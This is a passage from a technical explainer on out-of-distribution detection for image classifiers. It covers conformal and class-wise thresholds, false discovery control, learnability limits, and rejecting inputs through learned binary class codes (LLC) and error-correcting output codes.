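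An operator who wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold. One approach, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits to Tong and colleagues, picks a calibration score by its rank so that the error rate stays below a limit with high probability. If the threshold is the k-th most suspicious of n calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

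$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \ge k\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

For 1,000 calibration images, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the largest k that works is 39. The threshold moves from the 50th most suspicious score to the 39th, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3.9% but makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this kind of guarantee for every α at once, and they also find that the guarantee can reduce the ability to detect outliers.

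### Many inputs and several detectors

A low false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that most flags are correct. If 50,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs arrive, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 80% of the OOD inputs raises 2,500 false alarms and 800 correct ones. An operator who pays for every follow-up may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen level q for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most jq/m, and flags the first j inputs.

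Conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so it isn't obvious that this works for them. If the pictures in that set happen to be more ordinary than usual, every new input will look more suspicious than it should. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in using conformal p-values together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, fails under this dependence. With a nominal error rate of 5% and a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, it wrongly reports outliers 20.5% of the time.

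The procedure also needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. For the batch of 51,000 inputs and q = 10%, the procedure must therefore flag either no inputs or at least 510, so if the batch contained only a few outliers, they would go unflagged even if they were obvious.

A related problem is that running several detectors on each input can raise the combined false-alarm rate above the target. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three anomaly scores to a 5% false-alarm rate each and accepts an input only if it passes all three thresholds. The combined rate could be as high as 15% if the detectors flag different ID inputs. Calibrating each score to a third of 5% would keep the combined rate within 5%.

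### A threshold for each class

False-alarm rates can also differ widely between classes when the overall rate is 5%. Suppose a classifier knows cats and dogs, and one threshold flags 1% of the cats and 9% of the dogs. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 5%. If 90% of the pictures later show dogs, the overall rate rises to 8.2%, although cats and dogs look the same as before. A change in the class proportions alone is called label shift.

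Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that false-alarm rates differed between classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their simulations, the overall false-alarm rate drifted further from 5% as the class proportions moved further from the original ones. The drift on CIFAR-10 was about one percentage point, or about 10,000 extra false alarms per million familiar images. They also note that an attacker could exploit this by sending many inputs from the most often flagged classes, which might lead the operator to make the detector less sensitive.

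To fix this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each class, and the detector applies the threshold for whichever class the classifier chose. In the example, cats and dogs would each have a 5% false-alarm rate, and so would any mixture of them. In Guarrera and colleagues' experiments, the rates varied much less across classes and the detectors caught OOD inputs about as well under label shift.

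Each threshold is set for a predicted class, since the true class of a new input is unknown. If the classifier mistakes some dogs for cats, for example, an influx of dogs changes the mix of pictures the cat threshold is applied to, so the false-alarm rate can still change.

Setting a separate threshold for each class also requires more data. A calibration set of 1,000 images has about 100 for each CIFAR-10 class, which gives a margin of roughly 4.3 percentage points around each 5% target. OpenOOD provides 5,000 ID validation images for ImageNet, or five per class, but a conformal threshold at 5% requires at least 19 per class.

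### Holding out classes to tune the score

None of these rules improves the score itself. The earlier section described detectors with internal parameters that people usually tune on OOD samples, and Mondal and colleagues tune those parameters with ID data alone. They treat some of the known classes as if they were unknown:

1. Choose some classes at random, remove them from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
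2. Use pictures from the removed classes as simulated OOD data, and pictures from the remaining classes as ID data.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector parameters that give the highest average AUROC over all the new classifiers.
4. Do this for several numbers of removed classes, and keep the number that works best on freshly drawn tuning samples.
5. Apply the chosen parameters to the original classifier, which knows every class.

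They compared this with the two cheaper substitutes from the earlier section, random noise and slightly altered ID images. The alteration, known as adversarial perturbation, shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the training loss for image x with label y, and ε is the size of the change. Earlier work often set the strength of both substitutes by hand. Mondal and colleagues tried three strengths of each and used fresh samples to choose among them, as they did for the number of removed classes.

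The ranking changes mentioned earlier can be large. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, tuning on noise ranked ASH first of five detectors, with an AUROC of 78.4%, and PLF fourth, with 65.4%. After tuning on removed classes, PLF ranked first, with 78.7%, and ASH last, with 76.5%. Switching between OpenOOD's own outlier datasets also changed the ranking.

The next table shows how often removed classes gave a higher AUROC than both substitutes. ReAct caps unusually high activity in a late layer of the network, VRA and PLF reshape that layer's activity in more elaborate ways, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training images. The ImageNet tests cover two networks trained on all 1,000 classes and one trained on 200.

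| Detector | Parameters to tune | CIFAR tests won (of 12) | ImageNet tests won (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

With three methods competing, each would win about four tests in 12, or five in 15, by chance. Removed classes helped most with PLF, the detector with the most parameters, and on ImageNet they were no better than chance for the three detectors with one parameter. (Mondal and colleagues write that PLF won all five tests on one ImageNet network, but their AUROC figures show three wins, the number used here.) The KNN wins on CIFAR-10 were all by less than 0.1 points, but some of the PLF differences were large. On handwritten digits shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, PLF scored 51.8% after tuning on noise, barely better than guessing, and 78.7% after tuning on removed classes. PLF has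 seven parameters, which leaves a lot of room to fit peculiarities of noise that real pictures don't share.

The harder comparison is with tuning on OpenOOD's validation outliers. Each cell below gives the AUROC after tuning on those outliers, then after tuning on removed classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
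| ReAct | 87.1%, 87.5% | 90.4%, 91.0% | 77.4%, 77.4% | 93.7%, 92.6% |
| ASH | 75.3%, 78.0% | 78.5%, 80.7% | 78.2%, 78.2% | 95.7%, 95.3% |
| KNN | 90.6%, 90.5% | 93.0%, 92.8% | 71.1%, 71.5% | 90.2%, 89.9% |
| VRA | 88.9%, 87.4% | 92.1%, 91.6% | 77.8%, 75.3% | 94.9%, 91.9% |
| PLF | 89.7%, 86.8% | 92.7%, 90.6% | 76.8%, 78.1% | 95.3%, 91.9% |

On CIFAR-100, no difference was larger than 1.3 points. Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable, which is fair for the one-parameter detectors. But VRA and PLF, which gained the most over noise, also lost the most without real outliers, up to 3.4 points.

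The main drawback is retraining. The experiments required 50 extra classifiers for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each network on the full ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues report that each experiment took roughly 30 minutes on a workstation, but that almost certainly doesn't include training 30 ImageNet classifiers from scratch. They also warn that the method could need a lot of compute for large language models. Much of the retraining may be unnecessary, because changing the number of removed classes from 10 to 40 on the 200-class version of ImageNet moved each detector's average AUROC by less than a point. A developer could probably choose one number of classes to remove without testing others.

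The method also doesn't set an operating threshold, because it tunes parameters for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The developer still has to calibrate the tuned detector, for example with the quantile rule, on ID images not used for tuning. It would be hard to set the threshold from the removed classes, because their scores come from the extra classifiers and the original classifier may score images differently. Those scores could give a rough idea of the miss rate on similar new classes, but not on selfies.

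### Why the miss rate stays unknown

A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the conformal guarantee, flagging 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that how many outliers a detector catches depends on the score. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) adds that controlling false alarms often leaves little power to detect outliers. We can't tell from ID data whether a score is good enough, because the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs on the accepted side of the threshold. With the same detector, calibration set and threshold, one kind of outlier can have a miss rate of 10% and another 90%.

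Conformal methods can limit misses if there are examples of what the detector should catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* does this for fire alarms, where the target is known and people can photograph it. For robots, whose failures are harder to anticipate, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds only the false-alarm rate. It explains that a guarantee of detection would need either failure data or assumptions about the OOD inputs.

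Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this limit precise. In their setting, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled ID inputs and chooses a detector from a fixed set H. Each detector either names a known class or flags the input. Its risk R_D is its average loss on a mixture D of ID and OOD inputs, in proportions that the algorithm doesn't know. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of such mixtures if some algorithm satisfies

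$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture D in the collection. The same bound ε(n) has to cover all of them.

If the collection contains every possible mixture, OOD detection is provably not learnable for any H with at least two different ways of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged. The difficulty is that ID and OOD inputs can overlap. For example, some plastic display food looks exactly like real food in a photograph. If 1% of such pictures show plastic, the detector should accept them, and if 99% do, it should flag them. The ID sample is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose well in both.

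Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, this time for the collection of all mixtures whose ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions. The result requires three conditions on H. For every input, H must contain a detector that flags it. H must place no limit on how many distinct inputs a detector can accept. H must also have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet these conditions when the space of possible inputs is infinite. The problem is that a finite sample never covers the whole ID region, so an unfamiliar picture might be a dish that nobody has photographed yet, or it might not be food.

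Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar result for a goal closer to practice. A classifier h comes with a selector c, which gives the probability of accepting each input. The aim is to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_S(h,c) + \alpha\,m(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(c) \ge a_{\min}$$

Here R_S is the classifier's average loss on accepted ID inputs, m is the miss rate, a is the share of ID inputs accepted, and α is now the weight on misses. To succeed, an algorithm would have to come close to the optimum, with high probability, for every ID distribution, every OOD distribution and every proportion of the two, using only a finite ID sample whose required size is known in advance. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this unless all the candidates share the same selector. The quantile rule can meet the constraint on a(c), which involves only ID inputs, but ID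 data alone don't determine the miss rate.

They also derive the best possible score for a given classifier:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,a_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

Here r(x) is the expected loss if the classifier labels x, and the fraction compares how likely x is under the two distributions. ID data can help estimate the denominator, but not the numerator.

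### Assumptions that make detection learnable

These theorems require one algorithm to handle every case, including very contrived ones, so they don't imply that detectors fail on ordinary pictures. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which restrictions make the problem solvable. They distinguish uniform learning, where a sample size fixed in advance works for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm eventually stops but may need more data in some cases than in others. Every row below assumes that ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions.

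| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ between the regions | Possible | Possible if the ID region's diameter is below a fixed limit |
| A smooth (Hölder-continuous) density for the ID data or for the OOD data | Possible | Possible under the same limit |
| A convex ID region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
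| A convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible, even with the limit |

The gap assumption leads to a simple detector that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. No OOD input can be that close, so the detector never misses one, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the training examples fill the ID region. But τ depends on the OOD data, so it can't be determined from ID data alone. The assumption may also fail inside a trained network, as it did when Li and colleagues' network represented unfamiliar dogs much like cats. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, that near-OOD detection may not be, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

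A deployed system can also gather the missing information as it runs. Franc and colleagues record its inputs without labelling them, train a second model to distinguish them from known ID data, and use that model to estimate the fraction in their optimal score. They still set the final threshold on ID data. On ImageNet with a difficult set of near-OOD images, this cut their overall measure of risk from 17.5% with the MSP to 6.4%. Half of the recorded inputs were OOD, and these OOD inputs came from the same dataset as the test outliers. The gain would probably be smaller if outliers were rare or a new kind appeared each month.

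## Training a network to output a binary code for each class

Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, used class codes to make ordinary classifiers more accurate. The codes were not originally meant for unfamiliar inputs, but they also offer a way to reject inputs without a tuned cut-off.

### Error-correcting output codes

Many learning algorithms of the time worked best on yes-or-no questions. Dietterich and Bakiri split a problem with many classes into several such questions:

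1. Give each class its own binary string, the class code.
2. For each bit position, train a binary classifier to predict that bit.
3. Run all the binary classifiers on a new input and join their answers into an instance code.
4. Choose the class whose code has the smallest Hamming distance to the instance code, meaning the fewest differing bits.

Their example is a six-bit code for handwritten digits. The bits record whether a digit contains a vertical line, a horizontal line, a diagonal line, a closed curve, a curve open to the left and a curve open to the right. The table compares one possible output of the six classifiers, 110001, with some of the class codes.

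| Digit | Class code | Bits that differ from 110001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100000 | 2 |
| 4 | 110000 | 1 |
| 5 | 110010 | 2 |
| 6 | 001101 | 4 |
| 7 | 001000 | 4 |

No digit has the code 110001, but the code for 4 is the closest, so the system outputs 4, in effect treating the last bit as a mistake.

This doesn't always work. The codes for 4 and 5 differ only in the fifth bit, so if that classifier makes a mistake on a 4, the result is exactly the code for 5. If every pair of class codes differs in at least d bits, the nearest code is still the right one after up to

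$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong bits. The six-bit code has d = 1 and guarantees no corrections. Dietterich and Bakiri also give a 15-bit code for the digits with d = 7, which can correct any three wrong bits. The common alternative of one bit per class, set to 1 for that class only, has d = 2 and can't correct any.

Extra bits help only if their classifiers err on different inputs. If two bits divide the classes the same way, their classifiers learn the same task and tend to err on the same inputs. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore look for codebooks in which no two bit positions are similar or nearly opposite. In one test, decision trees predicted the pronunciation of letters in English words. With an error-correcting code they got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree that chose among all the classes and 66.7% for an earlier code whose bits had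 meanings, like those in the digit example.

### How LLC learns the codes

Dietterich and Bakiri fixed the codes before training. Kusupati and colleagues' method, LLC ("Learning Low-dimensional binary Codes"), learns them from the same labelled images used to train the network. Ten bits would be enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a different code, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. LLC normally uses 20, which makes training easier and leaves more than a million codes unassigned.

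Phase 1 learns the codebook by solving

$$\min_{C,\,P,\,\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\operatorname{sign}(C)\,P\,F(x_i;\theta),\; y_i\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its class.
- F(xᵢ; θ) is the network's representation of the image, a list of 2,048 numbers for the ResNet50 network used here. The network's weights are θ.
- P is a matrix that reduces those 2,048 numbers to b numbers, one for each bit of the code.
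- C is a matrix of real numbers with one row per class and one column per bit. Taking the sign of each entry gives +1 or −1, and each row of signs is a class code. (LLC writes its bits as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.)
- 𝓛 is the softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is −log of the correct class's softmax probability.

A class scores highly when the image's b numbers have the same signs as the class's code. Suppose there are three bits and an image's numbers are 2, −1.5 and 0.5. A class with code (+1, −1, +1) scores 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4, and a class with code (−1, +1, +1) scores −2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −3.

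The sign function makes C hard to train because a tiny change to an entry almost never changes its sign, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. Kusupati and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which applies the sign function when computing the scores but ignores it when computing the gradients. An entry of 0.01, for example, counts as +1 in the scores. If gradient updates lower it below zero, it counts as −1.

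After phase 1, the 20-bit network classified 72.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77% for a standard ResNet50. Only the class codes are binary at this stage, and an image can be classified correctly even if one of its numbers has the wrong sign. If the three numbers above were 2, −1.5 and −0.5, the first class would still score higher, with 3 against −4, even though the image's signs would no longer match that class's code.

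Phase 2 keeps the codebook fixed and trains every bit separately:

$$\min_{P,\,\theta}\ \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{b} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(P_j\,F(x_i;\theta)),\; t_{ij}\big), \qquad t_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(C_{y_i,j}) + 1}{2}$$

Here Pⱼ is the j-th row of P, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the j-th number into a probability that the bit is +1. The target tᵢⱼ is bit j of the correct class's code, converted from +1 and −1 to 1 and 0. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which for a probability q and a target t is

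$$\mathrm{BCE}(q,t) = -t\log q - (1-t)\log(1-q)$$

For the image with numbers 2, −1.5 and −0.5, the three bits of the correct code contribute losses of 0.13, 0.20 and 0.97. Most of the loss now comes from the wrong bit, which phase 1 did little to correct. This approach follows Dietterich and Bakiri, but uses one network instead of many separate classifiers. Phase 2 raised accuracy to about 74.6%.

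### Exact and minimum-Hamming decoding

The trained network outputs b numbers for an image x, and their signs form the instance code g(x). Kusupati and colleagues compare two ways of turning this code into a class.

Exact decoding chooses the class whose code equals g(x). Storing the codebook in a lookup table makes decoding time almost independent of the number of classes. But if even one bit is wrong, g(x) usually matches no class's code, and otherwise it matches the code of the wrong class.

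Minimum-Hamming decoding chooses the class c whose code h_c is nearest:

$$\arg\min_c\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_c - g(x) \rVert_1$$

Each differing bit adds 2 to the sum of absolute differences, so half the sum is the Hamming distance. This method tolerates some wrong bits but, like the softmax, assigns every input to a known class.

To test whether learning the codes was worthwhile, Kusupati and colleagues also trained networks on three codebooks fixed in advance. The first was random. For the second, they took the 2,048 weights that a standard ResNet50 has for each class in its final layer, compressed them to 20 numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD), and used the signs of those numbers as the code. For the third, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in which image representations and class labels are most strongly correlated, and again took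 the signs.

| 20-bit codebook | Distinct codes for 1,000 classes | Exact decoding | Minimum-Hamming decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 64.07% | 66.91% |
| CCA | 813 | 55.17% | 57.03% |
| SVD | 969 | 65.12% | 69.18% |
| Learned (LLC) | 1,000 | 68.82% | 74.57% |

The learned codebook's accuracy is within 2.5 points of the standard classifier's, although it compresses each image to 20 bits. Exact decoding lowers its accuracy by another 5.75 points because it misses images whose instance code is closest to the right class code but doesn't equal it.

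### Code collapse

Code collapse occurs when several classes end up with the same code, so no decoder can tell them apart. The CCA codebook has 813 distinct codes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The validation set has the same number of images in each class, so even a perfect network that picked one class per code could classify only 81.3% of the images correctly. CCA's accuracy was far lower, so collapse wasn't its only problem.

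Short codes make collapse more likely. If each of K classes receives a random b-bit code, the expected number of pairs that share a code is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2^{\,b+1}}$$

If 1,000 classes are given random codes, an average of about 15 pairs of classes will share a code with 15 bits, but only 0.5 with 20 bits. LLC produced 990 distinct codes with 15 bits and 1,000 with 20. In *Deep Hashing with Semantic Hash Centers for Image Retrieval*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave random 16-bit codes to 555 kinds of bird, and at least two kinds received the same code.

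Distinct codes can differ in only one bit, though 20 bits leave room for wider spacing. Choosing a code rules out at most 211 of the 1,048,576 possible strings (itself and those within two bits of it), so it is possible to choose at least 4,969 codes that all differ in three or more bits, enough to correct any single wrong bit. LLC's objectives don't require this spacing, so one wrong bit may turn one class's code into another's.

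### Why longer codes hurt exact decoding

| Length of learned code | Distinct codes | Exact decoding | Minimum-Hamming decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 990 | 67.20% | 71.03% |
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 68.82% | 74.57% |
| 25 bits | 1,000 | 67.93% | 74.79% |
| 30 bits | 1,000 | 67.51% | 75.13% |

Kusupati and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 15 bits to code collapse. But with 990 distinct codes, at most 20 classes can share a code with another class. Collapse can therefore directly explain at most 2 of the 3.5 points lost under minimum-Hamming decoding. The shorter code probably also separates the remaining classes less well.

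Beyond 20 bits, accuracy rises with minimum-Hamming decoding but falls with exact decoding. Longer codes give minimum-Hamming decoding more information, but exact decoding needs every additional bit to be right. The average number of wrong bits rises from 0.8 for the 20-bit network to 1.5 for the 30-bit network. The drop in exact accuracy is small, about 1.3 points, and Kusupati and colleagues give no error bars because training took a lot of compute.

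The drop would be much larger if the bits failed independently. A 20-bit network with 96% of its bits right would then get all 20 right on only 44% of images, and a 30-bit network with 95% right would get all 30 right on only 21%. The actual figures are 69% and 68%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of images. Images with at least one wrong bit have an average of about 2.6 wrong bits for the 20-bit network and 4.6 for the 30-bit one. This concentration helps exact decoding but limits error correction, as Dietterich and Bakiri warned.

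Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, analyse this limit mathematically. They model each binary classifier's output as the correct value plus random noise. If the noise is independent, the extra error caused by using codes falls exponentially as the Hamming distance d between the codes grows. But some noise may come from a class and affect many bits together. An image of a dog that looks like a wolf, for example, could push every bit towards the side that contains wolves. For codes that are all the same distance apart and contain equally many 1s, the effective distance is then

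$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_c^2\, d/2}$$

where σ₀² is the variance of each bit's own noise and σ_c² is the variance of the noise from each class. However long the code is, d_eff can't exceed 2/σ_c². With variances of 0.6 and 0.2, increasing d from 6 to 24 raises the effective distance only from 5 to 8, and the limit is 10. LLC's codes aren't evenly spaced, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but it does suggest why the gains from extra bits shrink.

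### Why a standard network can't simply be given codes

Kusupati and colleagues froze a standard ResNet50 classifier and trained only a small layer, the projection P, to output the learned 20-bit codes. Exact decoding then reached only about 21%. When they also retrained the network's last three layers, it rose to about 68%.

Standard classification and predicting code bits require different arrangements of the classes. A standard classifier needs a representation in which each class can be separated from the others. Predicting a bit requires one in which a single flat boundary can separate a whole group of classes from all the rest. If four classes sit at the corners of a square, a straight line can cut off any one corner, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. A representation with 2,048 numbers allows many more ways to divide classes than a square does,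 but 20 different boundaries each have to divide 1,000 classes, and exact decoding requires all 20 bits to be right. Even if 92.5% of the bits were right and the errors were independent, only 21% of images would match their class code.

The reverse works well, since Kusupati and colleagues reached 75.51% accuracy when they froze the network trained on codes and added an ordinary linear classifier. A more capable network also helps. With exact decoding on the learned codebook, ResNet50 reached 68.82%, while MobileNetV1, a much smaller network, reached 53.23%.

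Frozen features can support codes if the bits are easier to learn and there are many more of them. Kumoi and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each bit on frozen ResNet50 features. One code was each class's number in binary. The other had one bit for every pair of classes, which separated that pair from all the rest. They chose the class whose code best matched the classifiers' outputs, so an exact match wasn't necessary.

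| ImageNet classes | Error with numbers in binary | Error with one bit per pair | Error of an ordinary linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.6% (4 bits) | 3.7% (120 bits) | 3.7% |
| 128 | 68.2% (7 bits) | 10.2% (8,128 bits) | 12.1% |
| 256 | 87.1% (8 bits) | 12.8% (32,640 bits) | 15.6% |

A developer who wants a 20-bit code for 1,000 classes therefore has to retrain at least part of the network.

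### Which class gets which code

Dietterich and Bakiri assigned their codes to classes arbitrarily. They tried five random assignments of a 61-bit code on the pronunciation task, and accuracy ranged only from 73.3% to 73.8%. For a long time, most researchers took this to mean that the assignment didn't matter.

In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) tested every possible assignment of codewords to classes on three ten-class datasets, about 3.6 million per codebook. They could do this because ten classes can be divided into two groups in only 512 ways, so they could train one classifier for each division and reuse it. With an 8-bit code and linear classifiers on handwritten digits, accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88.5%, depending only on which digit received which code. Five random assignments would be unlikely to include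 the best or worst. They also found that assignment matters more for short codes than for long ones.

The best assignments gave similar codes to similar classes. Evron and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s = \lVert D_{\text{classes}} - D_{\text{codes}} \rVert_F$$

The score compares two matrices, each with one entry for every pair of classes. The first records how different the two classes are, the second records the Hamming distance between their codes, and both are scaled to the same overall size. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, so a low score means that similar classes have similar codes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged about 32.5% for the lowest scores and 25.5% for the highest. A bit that has the same value for cats and dogs is easier to learn than one that has to separate them. If all the codes are equally far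 apart, every assignment of codes to classes has the same score, and which one is chosen matters much less.

LLC seems to learn some of this structure by itself. When Kusupati and colleagues grouped 50 animal classes by their learned codes, the birds separated from the amphibians. For each of the 1,000 classes, they also ranked the others by similarity, once using the codes and once using a standard network's class weights. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.3 for learned codes and 0.005 for random ones. This structure may explain part of LLC's lead over the random codebook.

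Research on image search, where networks use binary codes to find similar pictures quickly, supports the same idea. Yin, Yin and colleagues (*Codebook-Centric Deep Hashing*, 2025) started with random class codes and periodically reassigned them during training, giving each class a code close to those of its images. With 16-bit codes, this raised mean average precision, which measures how highly a search ranks relevant pictures, from 85.1% to 87.3% for car models and from 70.7% to 74.0% for birds. With 64-bit codes, the gains were only about 1.5 points, which fits Evron and colleagues' finding about short codes.

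Moving similar classes closer together also leaves fewer bits to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore optimise for similarity while enforcing a minimum distance between codes, which was three bits for the 555 kinds of bird. They reported large gains in image search. But in the later tests by Yin and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same researchers, Chen's method did slightly worse at 16 bits than one that spaces codes apart and assigns them arbitrarily. Arbitrary codes are also still used in *BitLM* (2026), a language model that generates text through binary codes, where each token's code is its ID number in binary.

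Some researchers do the opposite and give similar classes distant codes, so that it takes more wrong bits to confuse them. Evron and colleagues found that this gave lower ordinary accuracy, but they suggest, without having tested it, that it may help against attackers who alter images to cause errors. Their experiments used linear classifiers and decision trees, so the assignment could matter less in a deep network that can learn difficult divisions.

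## Rejecting an input whose code belongs to no class

The 20-bit codebook that Kusupati and colleagues trained on ImageNet uses 1,000 codes and leaves more than a million unassigned. If an image's instance code is unassigned, a detector can flag the image as OOD. For example, in a six-bit code for handwritten digits, the output 110001 belongs to no digit. Ordinary minimum-Hamming decoding treats it as a 4 with one wrong bit, while a detector that requires an exact match flags the image.

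### The rule

The developer first stores every class code in a lookup table. For each new image x, the detector then follows these steps:

1. Run the trained network to get b numbers, one per bit.
2. Take the sign of each number to form the instance code g(x). A number that is exactly zero counts as +1.
3. Look up g(x) in the table.
4. If it equals a class code, accept the image and output that class.
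5. If it equals none, flag the image as OOD.

A more lenient version tolerates a few wrong bits. It accepts x if

$$\min_c\, d_H\big(g(x), h_c\big) \le r$$

where d_H is the Hamming distance, h_c is the code of class c and r is a fixed radius. All the codes within r bits of a class code form its Hamming ball. Radius 0 is exact matching. With r = b the rule accepts everything and becomes minimum-Hamming decoding.

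Kusupati and colleagues give two different rules for rejecting an image. In the introduction, they flag an image if its code is more than a Hamming distance of 1 from every class code. In the later section on OOD detection and in the appendix, they flag it unless its code exactly matches a class code. They probably tested exact matching, since the appendix describes the experiments. The choice matters when reimplementing the method because, with 20-bit codes, the first rule accepts 21 codes per class instead of one.

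### The thresholds that remain

The rule needs no tuning, but it still has thresholds, namely the radius and a cut-off for each bit. Each bit is set by the sign of a number, which means comparing that number with zero, or equivalently comparing the bit's probability with 0.5. A 20-bit detector therefore has 21 thresholds, all of which the designer fixes before seeing any OOD data. Zero is a natural choice for the bits because the second phase of LLC's training pushes each number to the correct side of it.

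Fixed thresholds make the detector less adjustable. With the MSP, an operator can move the threshold until 5% of familiar images raise a false alarm. The radius, however, must be a whole number, and with 20 bits and 1,000 classes only 0, 1 and 2 are useful, as the next table shows. If exact matching (radius 0) flags too many familiar images and radius 1 accepts too many unfamiliar ones, the operator can't choose a value in between.

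Taking signs also discards the size of each output. Outputs of 2, −1.5 and 0.5 give the code (+1, −1, +1), and so do outputs of 0.02, −0.015 and 0.005, although the second set could be read as weak evidence for every bit. When the outputs are this small, a slight change to the image could flip any of the three bits and turn an accepted code into a rejected one. The softmax also loses information, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change its output.

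### How much of the code space the classes occupy

A code of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and a ball of radius r contains

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{b}{i}$$

of them. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible codes. A thousand classes occupy 0.1% of them at radius 0 and at most 2% at radius 1, or less if some balls overlap. The next table gives the same upper limit for each length of code that Kusupati and colleagues trained.

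| Code length | Possible codes | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits (990 distinct class codes) | 32,768 | 3.0% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 33,554,432 | 0.003% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

These percentages are upper limits on the miss rate for OOD inputs that land on codes at random, and exact matching with 20 bits would miss about one such input in a thousand. Real OOD inputs don't land at random, because the network computes their bits from the same features it uses for known classes, so an image that shares features with a known class tends to share that class's bits too. LLC also gives similar classes similar codes, which crowds the class codes into the regions where near-OOD images are likely to fall.

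Suppose a classifier is trained on 64 dog breeds whose codes share 12 of their 20 bits. A dog of an unfamiliar breed will probably get those 12 bits too, which leaves 256 possible codes, 64 of which belong to the trained breeds. Even if the other eight bits were uniformly random, the detector would accept the dog 25% of the time. At radius 1, it might accept every unfamiliar dog, because all 256 codes can be within one bit of a class code if the 64 class codes are well spread. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to near-OOD inputs. They could be more accurate for far-OOD inputs, but those also have correlated bits, and the training does not push their codes away from the class codes.

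### Correcting some errors and detecting others

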